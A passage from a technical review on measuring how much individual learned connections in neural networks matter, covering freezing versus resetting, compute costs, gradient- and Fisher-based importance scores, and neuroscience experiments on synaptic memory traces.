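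A researcher who can tolerate some false positives can control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the connections reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values and making the threshold less strict as more connections pass. At a rate of 5%, a list of 100 connections would contain about five false positives.

The connections that pass still need to be retested with new seeds, because picking the largest effects out of thousands also picks measurements inflated by chance. This may have happened with Fakhar and Hilgetag's network. They chose it from 32 candidates because it had the highest score, 1,300 points, but it averaged 337 in the later experiments. Medvid and colleagues checked for this error by choosing the best plasticity settings for each network on the odd-numbered episodes and measuring the benefit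 on the even-numbered ones. On those, 74–92% of the advantage remained.

### Comparison with similar connections

Suppose that resetting a candidate connection raises the error by 0.05. Its learned change may be unusually large, and resetting any other connection that had changed as much might do the same harm. In step 8, the researcher tests this by picking, say, 20 connections with a similar strength and learned change and resetting each in turn. If resetting the candidate does more harm than resetting any of the 20, its position in the network probably matters as well as the size of its change. After a full sweep, this comparison needs no new tests because the results already exist. A researcher who freezes connections instead of resetting them has to take the learned changes from the untouched network, since a frozen connection has none.

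Both properties need matching. Kuroki and Isomura (2018), in *Task-Related Synaptic Changes Localized to Small Neuronal Population*, used a looser control on whole units. They trained four kinds of recurrent network to judge either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on a cue. They ranked the units by the average learned change in their incoming connections and silenced them ten at a time, in descending, ascending or shuffled order. In all but the network trained with a reward-modulated Hebbian rule, the units with the largest learned changes contributed most to performance. The shuffled order shows how much harm comes from silencing a given number of randomly chosen units, but it doesn't separate units whose connections changed a lot from units whose connections are strong.

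Broader controls are even less specific. *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026) concerns clusters of connections that form when a model with branching neurons learns a task. Shuffling the learned connectivity lowered performance, and shuffling which inhibitory connections were present lowered it to chance. For the excitatory connections, the researchers point out that this shows performance depends on the learned connectivity but doesn't separate the effect of the clusters from that of the rest.

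### What a full sweep costs

In Miconi's network, with its lifetimes of 20,000 time steps, freezing each connection before learning for 500 lifetimes takes

4,900 × 500 × 20,000 = 49 billion steps

The untouched network adds only 10 million steps, because all the frozen copies can share the same 500 control lifetimes. The sweep takes nearly five times as many steps as evolving the network, which took about 10 billion.

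Resets take much less computation because no network has to relearn the task. The researcher runs the 500 lifetimes once, saves the 500 finished networks, and resets one connection at a time in each. The tasks have only four pairs of stimuli, so a test of 20 trials can show each pair five times. At 50 steps per trial, the test takes 1,000 steps.

| | Freeze before learning | Reset after learning |
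|---|---|---|
| Steps spent on learning | 49 billion | 10 million |
| Steps spent on testing afterwards | none (the lifetime includes the test) | 2.45 billion |
| Learning repeated for each connection | yes | no |

Even 49 billion steps are feasible. Each step multiplies 4,900 weights by activities, which comes to about 240 trillion multiplications for the sweep, and updating the plastic weights adds a similar amount. A modern graphics processor can do trillions of multiplications per second, and the lifetimes can run in parallel because they don't depend on one another. But the computation grows quickly with network size. In a fully connected network, doubling the number of units quadruples both the number of connections to test and the computation per step. With lifetimes of the same length, a network of 200 units would need about 67 times as much computation as one of 70.

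Researchers can reduce computation by testing in two stages. A first pass with 20 lifetimes per connection takes about 2 billion steps, and running 500 new lifetimes for each of the 300 connections with the largest effects takes another 3 billion. The total is about a tenth of the steps needed to test every connection fully, but the first pass will miss some connections with small effects. Researchers could also use a score that requires no intervention to choose the candidates.

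Resets in a layered network allow a further shortcut. *SpikeFI* (Spyrou, Hamdioui and Stratigopoulos, 2024) describes a program that changes parts of a network and measures the damage. The program stores the activity of every layer in the untouched network, so after a change it only has to recompute the layers from that point on. In the paper's benchmark, which silenced single units, this cut running time by from 26% for changes in the first layer to 86% for changes in the last. The shortcut doesn't work in a recurrent network like Miconi's, because a change to any connection can affect every unit within a few steps.

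### Damage to one behaviour or to all of them

A connection may matter to a behaviour simply because the network can't do anything properly without it. Researchers can check for this by measuring other behaviours under the same intervention. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran this kind of test on a simulation of an old processor that ran video games and whose workings are fully known. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on and recorded which games still started. Forcing any one of 1,560 transistors on stopped all the games from starting. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one.

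Fakhar and Hilgetag report that Jonas and Kording called it "grossly misleading" to conclude that those 186 transistors were responsible for a particular game, because each transistor carries out a simple function that isn't specific to any behaviour. One game needed that function in order to start and the others didn't. Similarly, if freezing a connection prevents a network from learning only one of several tasks, that task depends on the connection changing, but the connection doesn't necessarily store anything about the task.

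Miconi's set-up is well suited to testing whether a connection matters only for specific tasks. There are 16 possible tasks, one for each way of assigning answers to the four pairs of stimuli, and the network learns one task per lifetime. A researcher could freeze a connection and run lifetimes on all 16. If the network became worse at learning every task, the connection would probably serve a general function, such as remembering the first stimulus. Running the full sweep on every task would take 784 billion steps, so this test makes sense only for connections that have already passed the main one.

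Each finished network has learned only one task, so resets need a different comparison here, and the untrained network provides it. Undoing a connection's learned change can remove at most what the network gained in its lifetime, unless other connections have come to depend on the new strength. If a reset makes the network perform worse than it did before it learned anything, the reset has disrupted more than the stored task.

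Performance may also have several parts. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) silenced selected units in 20 networks that could each do five decision tasks. It scored the number of completed trials separately from the quality of the choices. A single score would not have distinguished networks that failed to respond from networks that responded badly.

To show that a freeze affects task A more than task B, the researcher has to test the difference between the two effects directly. A significant effect on A and an insignificant one on B aren't enough, because an effect of 0.012 may just pass the threshold while one of 0.010 just fails. A difference in difficulty can also make an effect look specific, because a slight general impairment may show up only in the harder task. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage at one place harms A and spares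 B, while damage at another harms B and spares A. Differences in difficulty can't easily produce both results. Fakhar and Hilgetag object that a double dissociation still rests on damaging one element at a time, so it can miss effects that appear only when two elements fail together.

### Published sweeps over single connections

No published study appears to have frozen or reset the connections of a trained network one at a time. The computation required can't be the whole reason, given the figures above. The closest studies cut or altered connections in networks that had finished training.

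Fakhar and Hilgetag's network has 19 units and learned to play *Space Invaders* by evolution. It scored 337 on average, well above the 148 of random play but far below the human average of 1,652. They cut each of its 51 connections in turn and played 512 sets of 16 games per cut, a total of more than 400,000 games. As controls, they fed the intact network random noise, which lowered the score to 175, and shuffled its weights, which lowered it to 129. Silencing most units made little difference, but a few connections had a considerable effect when cut individually.

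The most damaging cut removed the connection from one unit to itself, yet silencing that whole unit, with all 11 of its connections, did no harm. The unit stood for "no action", and its self-connection kept that action from being chosen too often. Without that connection, the player tended to stand still. Silencing the whole unit also removed the input that drove it. Silencing units one at a time would therefore have missed this connection. The network had no plasticity, so these results concern connections set by evolution.

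Spyrou and colleagues tested more connections, in two spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses. One recognised handwritten digits with 97.8% accuracy, and the other recognised hand and arm gestures with 86.4% accuracy. They altered every connection into the output layer, one at a time, by setting its weight to 0, −10 or +10, or by flipping one of the eight bits that would store it in hardware. They report 9,240 tests on the first network and 61,952 on the second, which implies 840 and 5,632 connections. Cutting a connection by setting its weight to 0 reduced accuracy in only a few cases, and mostly by a small amount. A weight of +10 reduced accuracy more, because it could make the receiving unit fire almost regardless of its other inputs. The tests took 4.3 hours for the first network and 1.3 hours for the second on one graphics processor.

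In another experiment, they introduced random faults in groups of ten before training and left them in place while the digit network learned. The network learned more slowly but still reached its normal accuracy with up to 100 faults. Some of these faults held a connection at a fixed value from the start, which resembles freezing it, but others disabled whole units, and the design doesn't show the effect of any single fault.

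Studies that do stop plasticity freeze groups of connections rather than single ones. *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning* (2024) trained networks to classify small photographs with only chosen groups of connections allowed to change. With one group plastic, accuracy was about 40%, no better than a linear model, and making the most useful second group plastic raised it to about 46%. *Diverse synaptic plasticity mechanisms orchestrated to form and retrieve memories* compared freezing before and after learning in a simulated memory network. The network could still learn when the plasticity of inhibitory connections was blocked from the beginning, but its units fired at much higher rates. Blocking it only during recall made no notable difference.

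The nearest biological equivalent to a reset comes from the sea slug *Aplysia*. Reward training changes how easily certain neurons in its feeding circuit fire and how strongly they are electrically coupled. According to *Hard real-time closed-loop electrophysiology with the Real-Time eXperiment Interface (RTXI)*, Sieling and colleagues connected neurons from trained and untrained animals to a computer that added or subtracted simulated currents in real time. They could then imitate a learned change in an untrained circuit, or cancel it in a trained one, without altering the cells.

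## Predicting which connections matter before testing them

Testing every connection is feasible for the 4,900 in Miconi's evolved network, but a language model can have billions, and each intervention needs its own run. Researchers therefore often rank connections by a score that requires no intervention, and test only those near the top. Several of these scores rely on backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). One backward pass does this for all the weights and takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards.

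Most of the scores come from pruning and continual learning. Pruning removes weights to make a network smaller, so its scores estimate the effect of removing a weight. Continual learning aims to teach a network new tasks without losing earlier ones, so its scores estimate which weights matter for the earlier tasks. To estimate the effect of a reset instead, a researcher can replace the whole weight in the score with the learned change, written d below.

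### The size of the learned change

The simplest score is |d|, which in a plastic network is |A_ij P_ij(T)| at the end of a lifetime. Computing it requires only a saved copy of the initial weights.

Kuroki and Isomura found evidence that the size of learned changes is informative, though for units rather than single connections. Their four models of the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in switching between tasks, had 100 to 200 recurrent units and learned by different methods. In all four, the learned changes were concentrated in the incoming connections of a few units. After training, strong connections were concentrated in a few units in only one model.

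In Kuroki and Isomura's silencing tests, the most changed units contributed most to performance in every model except the one with the reward-modulated Hebbian rule. Across 20 networks with that rule, it made no significant difference whether they silenced the most or the least changed units first, which they attribute to redundancy.

Of the four learning methods, this Hebbian rule is the closest to those used in plastic networks. The changes it made to individual connections nearly followed a bell curve, with an excess kurtosis of 0.16. (Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and is zero for a bell curve.) In two of the other models, the excess kurtosis was 11.1 and 36.8, so a few connections there had changed far more than the rest.

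Kuroki and Isomura point out that in the three models where size predicted importance, the most changed units also tended to have larger changes in their connections from the inputs, which the Hebbian model could not change. Silencing a unit removes the effect of those connections too, so the experiment doesn't show that the changes in the recurrent connections caused the drop in performance.

The size of a learned change also depends on how the network is scaled. A rectified unit outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into a layer of these units and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, but doubles every learned change in the incoming weights. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) criticise measures based on how far a weight has moved because they have this kind of dependence.

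A connection's final change can also be much smaller than its total movement during learning. In *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning*, Van Rossum (2023) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, and after each example updated only the first-layer connections with the largest proposed updates. The set of selected connections kept changing. It scored about 0.6 on an index where about 0.01 would mean the same connections were always selected and 1 would mean all were selected equally often. He also notes that successive updates often partly undo one another, so a connection can move a long way and still end up close to where it started. Resetting that connection after learning would do little, but its temporary change may have affected what the other connections learned. Only freezing it before learning can test this.

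### Estimating a reset from slope and curvature

A better score also takes into account how strongly the loss responds to the connection. If all other weights stay at their final values, a Taylor expansion approximates the effect of changing one weight by a small amount δ:

change in loss ≈ g δ + ½ H δ²

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss at the final weight, and H is the curvature, the rate at which that slope changes. A reset moves the weight back by d, so δ = −d and

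rise in loss from a reset ≈ −g d + ½ H d²

The first term alone is the first-order score, which is the negative of the gradient times the learned change. Adding the second term gives the second-order score.

In the two-connection example, let the loss be half the squared error. The trained network has no error left, so g = 0. The slope of the loss rises by 1 when the weight rises by 1, so H = 1. With d = 0.3, the second-order score is ½ × 1 × 0.3² = 0.045. The reset leaves an error of 0.3, so the loss rises from 0 to ½ × 0.3² = 0.045. The score matches this rise exactly because the loss is a quadratic function of the weight. The first-order score is zero, although the reset brings back half of the original error.

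Training pushes the average slope towards zero, so the first-order score is least useful for the loss that training reduced. It works better for a behaviour that training didn't target. If the target in the example moved to 1.5 and the network learned nothing more, g would be −0.5. Resetting connection 1 would then raise the loss by 0.195, from 0.125 to 0.32. The first-order term accounts for 0.15 of that rise and the second-order term for 0.045.

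In a plastic network, the researcher calculates g and H for the effective weight during a test with plasticity switched off. The score also needs a smooth measure of performance, such as the margin between two answers, because most small changes to a weight leave the share of correct answers unchanged.

Freezing before learning requires a different derivative. Freezing a plastic connection this way means setting A_ij to zero for the whole lifetime, so the first-order estimate of the rise in loss is −A_ij × ∂L/∂A_ij, where L is the loss at the end. This derivative covers the whole lifetime and includes changes in how the other connections learn, but only for a small change in A_ij. Miconi and Kay's outer process already computes such derivatives for episodes of 30 trials, but Miconi judged his lifetimes of 20,000 steps too long for this. The score also has the same weakness as before, because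 a gradient-based outer process pushes the average of these derivatives over tasks towards zero.

The second-order score goes back to Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method that LeCun and colleagues published in 1989. A complete version also needs a curvature for every pair of weights. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025) points out that this is usually infeasible, because n weights require on the order of n² numbers. Miconi's network would need about 24 million, and a network with a million connections would need a trillion. Most methods therefore keep only the curvature of each weight by itself.

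Without the pairs, the scores can't be added up reliably. Resetting both connections in the example raises the loss by 0.18, but their separate scores add up to only 0.09, and the rest comes from the interaction between them. The same problem arises in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which scores a language model's weights one at a time and then removes a whole set. The paper shows that the sum of the scores is a first-order prediction of the effect of removing the set, which leaves out the interactions.

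### Fisher information

The average gradient over many examples can be zero because the examples pull in opposite directions. If the slope is +1 on half of them and −1 on the other half, the average is 0, although a small change to the weight would affect the loss on every example. Squaring the slopes before averaging prevents them from cancelling out:

F = average over examples of (slope of the loss on that example)²

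This is the Fisher score of a weight, F. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) notes that it doesn't depend on the weight's size. It measures how sensitive the network is to a small change in the weight, but not how much the weight changed during learning, d, so the matching estimate for a reset is ½ F d². The equivalent for pruning multiplies squared gradients by squared weights, as does one of the scores that *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) uses to rank whole blocks of models that control robots. Including d² also removes the problem of scale, because doubling a layer's weights doubles d and halves the gradients.

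F can stand in for the curvature H only under certain conditions. *Less is MoE* (2026) distinguishes the empirical Fisher, which uses the correct answers in the data, from the true Fisher, which uses answers drawn at random from the model's predictions. The true Fisher equals the curvature when the model is at its optimum and its predictions match the data. In the two-connection example, the empirical Fisher is 0 because the slope is zero for the correct target of 1. The true Fisher uses targets drawn from a bell curve centred on the output, with a variance of 1. The average squared slope is then 1, the same as H, so ½ F d² gives the correct 0.045. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* argues that the Fisher approximation isn't accurate enough in practice, and calculates the second-order terms from the actual curvature.

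Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used the Fisher score to decide how firmly to hold each weight in place. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, first trains a network on task A and then on task B with the loss

L_B + Σ ½ λ F_i (w_i − w_A,i)²

L_B is the loss on task B, w_A,i is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value, and the spring is stiffer when F is higher. This partially freezes all the weights at once, to different degrees.

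They trained networks on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. When all the springs were equally stiff, the network kept much of task A but couldn't learn task B properly. With stiffness set by F, it learned B without forgetting A. In a harder test with ten Atari games, where a score of 10 meant at least human level on all of them, ordinary training stayed below 1. The new method allowed one network to play several games, though not as well as ten separate networks. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that the method reduced forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits, but found that networks learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

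Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the score itself by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained on a single game. Noise that was smaller on weights with high F did less harm than equal noise on all the weights, so the score contained information about importance. They then tried only changes that should have had no effect according to the Fisher information, but these did as much harm as the noise that was smaller on high-F weights. They concluded that the method was "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant". Since the noise changed many weights at once, the test doesn't show whether the score was wrong about individual weights or missed the effect of changing several together.

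### Contributions along the path of training

The scores so far use only the slope and curvature at the end of training. Another approach follows each weight throughout training and records how much each of its movements lowered the loss. For connection k,

contribution of k = −Σ g_k(t) Δw_k(t)

where Δw_k(t) is the change in the weight at step t and g_k(t) is the slope at that moment. If the steps are very small, the contributions of all the connections add up to the total fall in the loss. In the two-connection example, the loss falls from 0.18 to 0, and since both weights always change by the same amount, each contributes 0.09.

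That is twice the 0.045 increase in loss from resetting one connection. If the connections did not interact and the loss were quadratic, each contribution would equal the second-order score, ½ H d². Here they do interact, and the path method splits the 0.09 from their interaction equally between them. Neither number predicts the lasting effect of freezing connection 1 before learning, which is zero.

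Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, divided the contribution by d², plus a small constant to prevent division by zero, and used the result as a measure of importance. In the example, this gives 0.09 / 0.09 = 1, the curvature. They used the measure like the Fisher score in elastic weight consolidation, to hold important weights near their old values while the network learned the next task. This reduced forgetting across five tasks, each with two of the ten digits. Unlike the Fisher score, the measure accumulates during training and needs no separate calculation afterwards. However, they estimated the slope from small batches of examples, and the same random variation affects both the slope and the weight change it produces, so the product of the two tends to exaggerate each contribution.

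Larger steps introduce another error. With a learning rate of 0.25, the first step in the example moves each weight by 0.15. The starting slope of −0.6 predicts a total fall in the loss of 0.18, but the actual fall is 0.135 because the slope flattens during the step. Over all of training, the first-order contributions add up to 0.24, a third more than the true total fall in the loss.

Lan and colleagues measured this error in real networks. Adding up first-order contributions overstated the fall in the loss by 75% in the best case and by more than 4,000% in the worst. Their method, loss change allocation, reduces the error by also calculating the slope halfway through each step and at the end, and dividing the step further if necessary. It calculates each slope on the whole training set instead of a small batch. The method kept the total error below 1%, but for a network with about 273,000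 parameters, the calculation took 18 to 20 seconds per step on one graphics processor, or about 26 hours for the 5,000 steps of training.

Depending on the network and training method, only 50% to 58% of the parameters that affected the loss at a typical step reduced it, and the rest increased it. Most weights alternated between the two, often because they were oscillating around a minimum. Measuring contributions over a short stretch of training could therefore produce a very different ranking from measuring them over the whole run.

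### Freezing layers that seemed to do harm

Lan and colleagues also tested some of their scores by freezing, though for whole layers. In a 20-layer ResNet that classified small photographs, the first and last layers both had contributions of the wrong sign, meaning that the changes in their weights had raised the loss over the whole of training. If contributions predicted the effect of freezing, freezing either layer at its random initial weights should have helped.

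| Network and layer | Contribution to the loss | Final loss with the layer frozen |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, last layer | raised it | lower |
| ResNet, first layer | raised it | no better |
| AllCNN, last layer | raised it | higher |

In a comparison with ten runs per condition, freezing the last layer of the ResNet lowered the loss on both training and test images. Freezing the first layer brought no net benefit, because the other layers then reduced the loss by less than before. Letting the first layer train to the point where it had helped most, then freezing it there, had the same result. In AllCNN, a different image network, freezing a layer with a harmful score made the result worse.

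A layer's contribution also depended on its timing relative to the other layers. These networks trained with momentum, so each update used gradients that were on average nine steps old. When Lan and colleagues reduced this delay for only the ResNet's last layer, its contribution changed from harmful to helpful, while those of the neighbouring layers became harmful. The score therefore measures what a layer did while the others learned as usual, but freezing that layer changes how the others learn. The same problem would affect single connections, but Lan and colleagues didn't freeze any.

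### Checking scores against interventions

*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) compared first-order predictions directly with measured effects in a language model. It scaled down the activity for one word or word fragment at one block and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. For the quarter of cases with the largest measured effects, on eight maths problems, the median effect was within about 10% of the first-order prediction. That is good accuracy for such a simple score, but the test covered activity rather than connections. The median also doesn't show how large the worst errors were, which matters because a ranking fails if a few important connections get low scores.

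*FAIR-Pruner* (2025) cites earlier evidence of such failures for whole units. In some layers, especially deeper ones, removing units with small first-order scores still noticeably raised the loss.

Different scores can also select different connections. Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, fine-tuned language and image models and found that the largest gradients tended to fall on small weights. But in an image model, the smallest 10% of weights still missed some of the 0.001% with the largest gradients. When they fine-tuned only a selected group of weights, choosing the smallest weights consistently worked better than choosing those with the largest gradients, so a large gradient was not the best guide to which weights to train. This result applies to large groups of weights, and changing small weights may have worked better partly because it disturbed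 less of what the model had already learned.

These are the scores and measured effects for connection 1 in the two-connection example. All are in units of loss except the size of the change.

| Score or intervention | Value | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Size of d | 0.3 | a small change at a sensitive connection |
| First-order score | 0 | effects at a minimum of the loss |
| Second-order score | 0.045 | large changes that the local curve doesn't fit, and interactions |
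| ½ F d², empirical Fisher | 0 | effects on examples the network already fits perfectly |
| ½ F d², true Fisher | 0.045 | the same as the second-order score, and differences between F and H |
| Contribution along the path | 0.09 | movements that mattered only through their effect on other connections' learning |
| Measured effect of a reset | 0.045 | |
| Measured lasting effect of freezing before learning | 0 | |

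Scores based on the final slope and curvature can all miss the same critical connection. Suppose a rectified unit receives a connection whose sending unit has activity 1, and learning lowered the connection's weight by 0.3. For some input, this reduced the unit's total from 0.2 to −0.1, so the unit became silent. A slight change to the weight now has no effect on the unit's activity for this input, so g, H and F are all zero. But fully resetting the weight raises the activity back to 0.2. If the network's answer depended on the unit being silent, the reset would change the answer even though all three scores are zero.

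A high score can mislead as well. Connection 1's path contribution is half of the network's total gain, yet the network eventually learns the task equally well if that connection never changes. Even an accurate estimate of a reset's effect applies to one connection, one loss and one set of test examples, and may not hold for the behaviour under study. A high score is therefore a good reason to test a connection early, but only the intervention can show whether it is critical.

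Testing a random sample of low-scoring connections helps estimate how many critical ones the ranking misses. In Miconi's network, a researcher might test the 300 connections with the highest scores and another 300 chosen at random from the remaining 4,600. If none of the random 300 had a detectable effect, the researcher could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the 4,600 have one. Up to about 46 critical connections could still have been ranked too low.

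## Necessary and sufficient changes

A large effect in a single-connection test can support three claims. The connection's learned change is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient, given the rest of the network, if adding it alone to the untrained network produces the behaviour. It contributes if it improves the behaviour, whether or not the behaviour would fail without it.

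Researchers can test whether a connection's learned change is necessary by resetting the connection to its initial strength in the trained network. They can test whether the change is sufficient by setting only that connection to its final strength in an untrained copy of the network. The connection's share of the improvement is the resulting loss or gain in performance divided by the network's total improvement.

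Necessity and sufficiency can also apply to learning rather than the finished behaviour. A connection's plasticity is necessary for learning if the network can't learn the task with that connection frozen from the start. It is sufficient if the network can learn the task when only that connection can change. In the two-connection example, the weights rise from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, and the output rises from 0.4 to its target of 1. Four tests on connection 1 give these results.

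| Test on connection 1 | Final w1 | Final w2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset it in the trained network | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Write its change into an untrained copy | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Freeze it before learning | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Let only this connection learn | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The plasticity of connection 1 is sufficient for learning but not necessary. Whether its learned change is necessary for the finished behaviour depends on the output the behaviour requires. If the output must be at least 0.9, both connections' changes are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. If 0.6 is enough, either change is sufficient alone, so neither is necessary. Each connection's share of the total gain is half in both cases, so the share is worth reporting even when the main question is yes-or-no.

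### When the two tests disagree

Resetting connection 1 and writing in its change give the same share because the output is a sum. If the signal instead passes through connection 1 and then connection 2, the output is w1 × w2. Training raises both weights from 0.1 to 1, and the output from 0.01 to 1. Resetting either connection lowers the output to 0.1, which removes 91% of the gain. Writing either change into the untrained copy raises the output from 0.01 to 0.1, only 9% of the gain. The share of each change therefore depends on whether the other connection has learned.

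Conversely, changes can be sufficient or nearly sufficient without being necessary when other changes can substitute for them. In Liao and colleagues' chart test, one group of weights preserved most of the gain on its own, yet resetting it did not reduce accuracy.

A claim that a change is unnecessary also needs evidence, because a small test may miss the effect. Suppose a rise in error of 0.02 counts as critical, and the difference between matched runs has a standard deviation of 0.045, as in the earlier example. If a reset raises the error by 0.001 on average over 500 lifetimes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.003 to 0.005, so the researcher can rule out a critical effect. With the same average over only 20 lifetimes, the interval would run from about −0.019 to 0.021, and a critical effect would still be possible.

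All the learned changes together are sufficient, because writing them into the untrained copy recreates the trained network. It is more informative to find how few are enough, a question that also arises for small sets of weights in language models. A researcher could rank the connections by one of the scores and copy over the learned changes in that order until the behaviour appears. If performance never falls as the set grows, a binary search finds the required number in about 13 tests for a network of 4,900 connections. The resulting set is sufficient, but another ranking might have produced a smaller one.

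### Criteria for a memory trace

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they ask whether a change at a synapse stores a memory. *Synaptic plasticity and memory* (2000), a review, states the hypothesis that plasticity occurs at the appropriate synapses while a memory forms, and is both necessary and sufficient for storing the information. The review concluded that there was much evidence for necessity but little for sufficiency. In *Elements of a neurobiological theory of the hippocampus*, Morris, Moser and colleagues (2003) described as widely accepted the weaker claim that plasticity is a critical component of learning and memory.

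The review also proposed criteria for judging the hypothesis. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) restate these criteria as four lines of evidence, each of which has a counterpart in an artificial network.

| Criterion | Evidence in an animal | Test in an artificial network | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Learning measurably changes synaptic strength | Subtract the initial strength from the final one | The connection changed |
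| Alteration before learning | Preventing the change prevents learning | Freeze before learning | Plasticity is necessary for learning |
| Alteration after learning | Undoing the change erases the memory | Reset | The change is necessary for the finished behaviour |
| Mimicry | Making the same change in an untrained animal creates the memory | Write the change into an untrained copy | The change is sufficient, given the rest |

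Detectability is the weakest criterion, since learning also changes connections that play no part in the behaviour. According to Abraham and colleagues, by far the most evidence from animals comes from alterations made before learning, and there is very little evidence that mimicry is possible. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* describes a synaptic model that helps explain why evidence for mimicry is so scarce. In this model, a memory is a specific pattern of synaptic strengths across a network, so an experimenter would have to know that pattern and reproduce it synapse by synapse.

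In an artificial network, mimicry only requires copying numbers. For a plastic network, the researcher sets P_ij to its learned value at the chosen connections and to zero everywhere else, then turns plasticity off. The network that receives these values must have the same base weights and coefficients as the trained network, because a change that works in one network may not work in another.

Brains may also store information outside their synapses. Abraham and colleagues write that there is still no conclusive proof that memories reside at synapses, and that researchers have found a growing number of other mechanisms that could hold them. *Memory Synapses Are Defined by Distinct Molecular Complexes* discusses an argument against synaptic storage based on experiments in which drugs caused amnesia by blocking protein production shortly after learning. In an artificial network, the researcher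 has a complete list of what can change. That list includes more than connections, because a recurrent network can also hold information in its ongoing activity. Clearing that activity before the test ensures that correct answers depend on the connections.

### Blocking the change before learning

In fear conditioning, an animal experiences a neutral stimulus, such as a tone, together with an electric shock, and later reacts to the tone alone. This learning depends on the lateral amygdala, a region deep in the brain. Synapses there can strengthen by gaining AMPA receptors, the proteins through which the receiving neuron responds to the transmitter glutamate.

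Rumpel, LeDoux and colleagues (2005), in *Postsynaptic receptor trafficking underlying a form of associative learning*, first tested whether they could detect the change in rats, and then blocked it. They used a virus to make amygdala neurons produce extra GluR1, one part of the receptor. More of it reached the synapses in rats that had received the tone and shock together than in rats that had received them at separate times. In a second series, they used a virus to make the neurons produce a fragment of GluR1 that prevents the receptors from entering synapses. Rats with this virus remembered the tone much less well than rats with a control virus. They had outlined the design at a conference in *Molecular Mechanisms of Learning Induced Synaptic Plasticity In Vivo* (2004).

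In the 2005 paper, blocking the delivery in as few as 10–20% of the neurons reduced memory. The other 80–90% could still learn normally, but they didn't fully compensate. Rumpel and colleagues concluded that the memory is widely distributed and has little redundancy. Training time may matter here, as it did in the two-connection example. Fear conditioning often takes only a few pairings, so it is unclear whether the unaffected neurons could have compensated with more training.

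The block acted on neurons, so it affected every synapse on them that would have gained these receptors. The 10–20% is a share of neurons, not synapses. The result is evidence that a large group of changes was necessary, but it doesn't show what any single synapse contributed.

Critics also questioned whether the virus blocked only this change. The fragment is 81 amino acids long and can bind several enzymes and other proteins that regulate many processes besides receptor delivery. The critics therefore argued that the experiment did not prove receptor delivery to be either necessary or sufficient for learning. Malinow, Rumpel and colleagues responded in *AMPA receptor trafficking and GluR1* (2005). Skipping the update of one weight in a computer has no such chemical side effects, though it can still alter the gate.

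### Switching a memory off and on

In *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014) intervened after learning and could reverse the intervention. Long-term potentiation (LTP) is a lasting increase in synaptic strength, which experimenters can produce with rapid bursts of stimulation. Long-term depression (LTD) is a lasting decrease, which they can produce with slow stimulation.

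The researchers gave a light-sensitive protein to neurons that carry sound information to the lateral amygdala of rats, so that light from an implanted fibre could activate these inputs in place of a tone. The rats had learned to press a lever for sugar water, and the researchers measured fear by how much pressing dropped while the light was on. The light had no effect at first, but it reduced pressing after ten pairings with a shock. Recordings from brain slices also met the detectability criterion. The ratio of two receptor currents, which rises as synapses strengthen, averaged 4.4 after paired training and 2.1 when light and shock had come at separate times.

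Twelve trained rats then received 900 light pulses at one per second, a pattern that produces LTD. A day later, the light no longer reduced their pressing. Five bursts of 100 pulses at 100 per second, which produce LTP, brought the fear back by the following day. A second round of LTD and LTP removed and restored it again. Only rats whose pressing had fallen by more than 30% on two successive days went on to this stage. This selection may have inflated the initial effect, but it is much less likely to explain why the fear disappeared and returned twice in the same animals.

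The average changes in strength were modest. In ten anaesthetised rats, the slow pulses lowered the response to light to 82% of its starting level and the bursts raised it to 118%. But averages over a whole pathway can hide larger changes at some synapses.

LTP alone did not create a memory. The bursts caused no fear of the light in two groups of untrained rats, nine animals in total, but they did in rats that had undergone paired training and then LTD. The multiplied weights in the earlier example behave the same way. If both connections have learned and the researcher resets connection 1, restoring its change raises the output from 0.1 back to 1. Making the same change in a network where connection 2 hasn't learned gives an output of only 0.1.

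Nabavi and colleagues offer two explanations for what the bursts lacked. Fear may require LTP at a particular subset of the inputs, perhaps those reaching neurons that the shock also activates, whereas the bursts strengthened inputs indiscriminately. Or the pairing may cause further changes that LTP at these inputs can't produce. They conclude that LTP at the auditory inputs "may be necessary but not sufficient" for the memory. Abraham and colleagues call the experiment the closest attempt at mimicry so far, although the bursts met the mimicry criterion only in rats that had already learned.

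The experiment also shows why the disappearance of a behaviour is not evidence that its learned changes have gone. Repeating the light without a shock eventually stops the fear, a process called extinction. If extinction weakened the same synapses, LTP should have brought the fear back, as it did after LTD, but in five rats it didn't. Similarly, an artificial network may stop showing a behaviour after further training because newer changes override the original ones, which are still in place.

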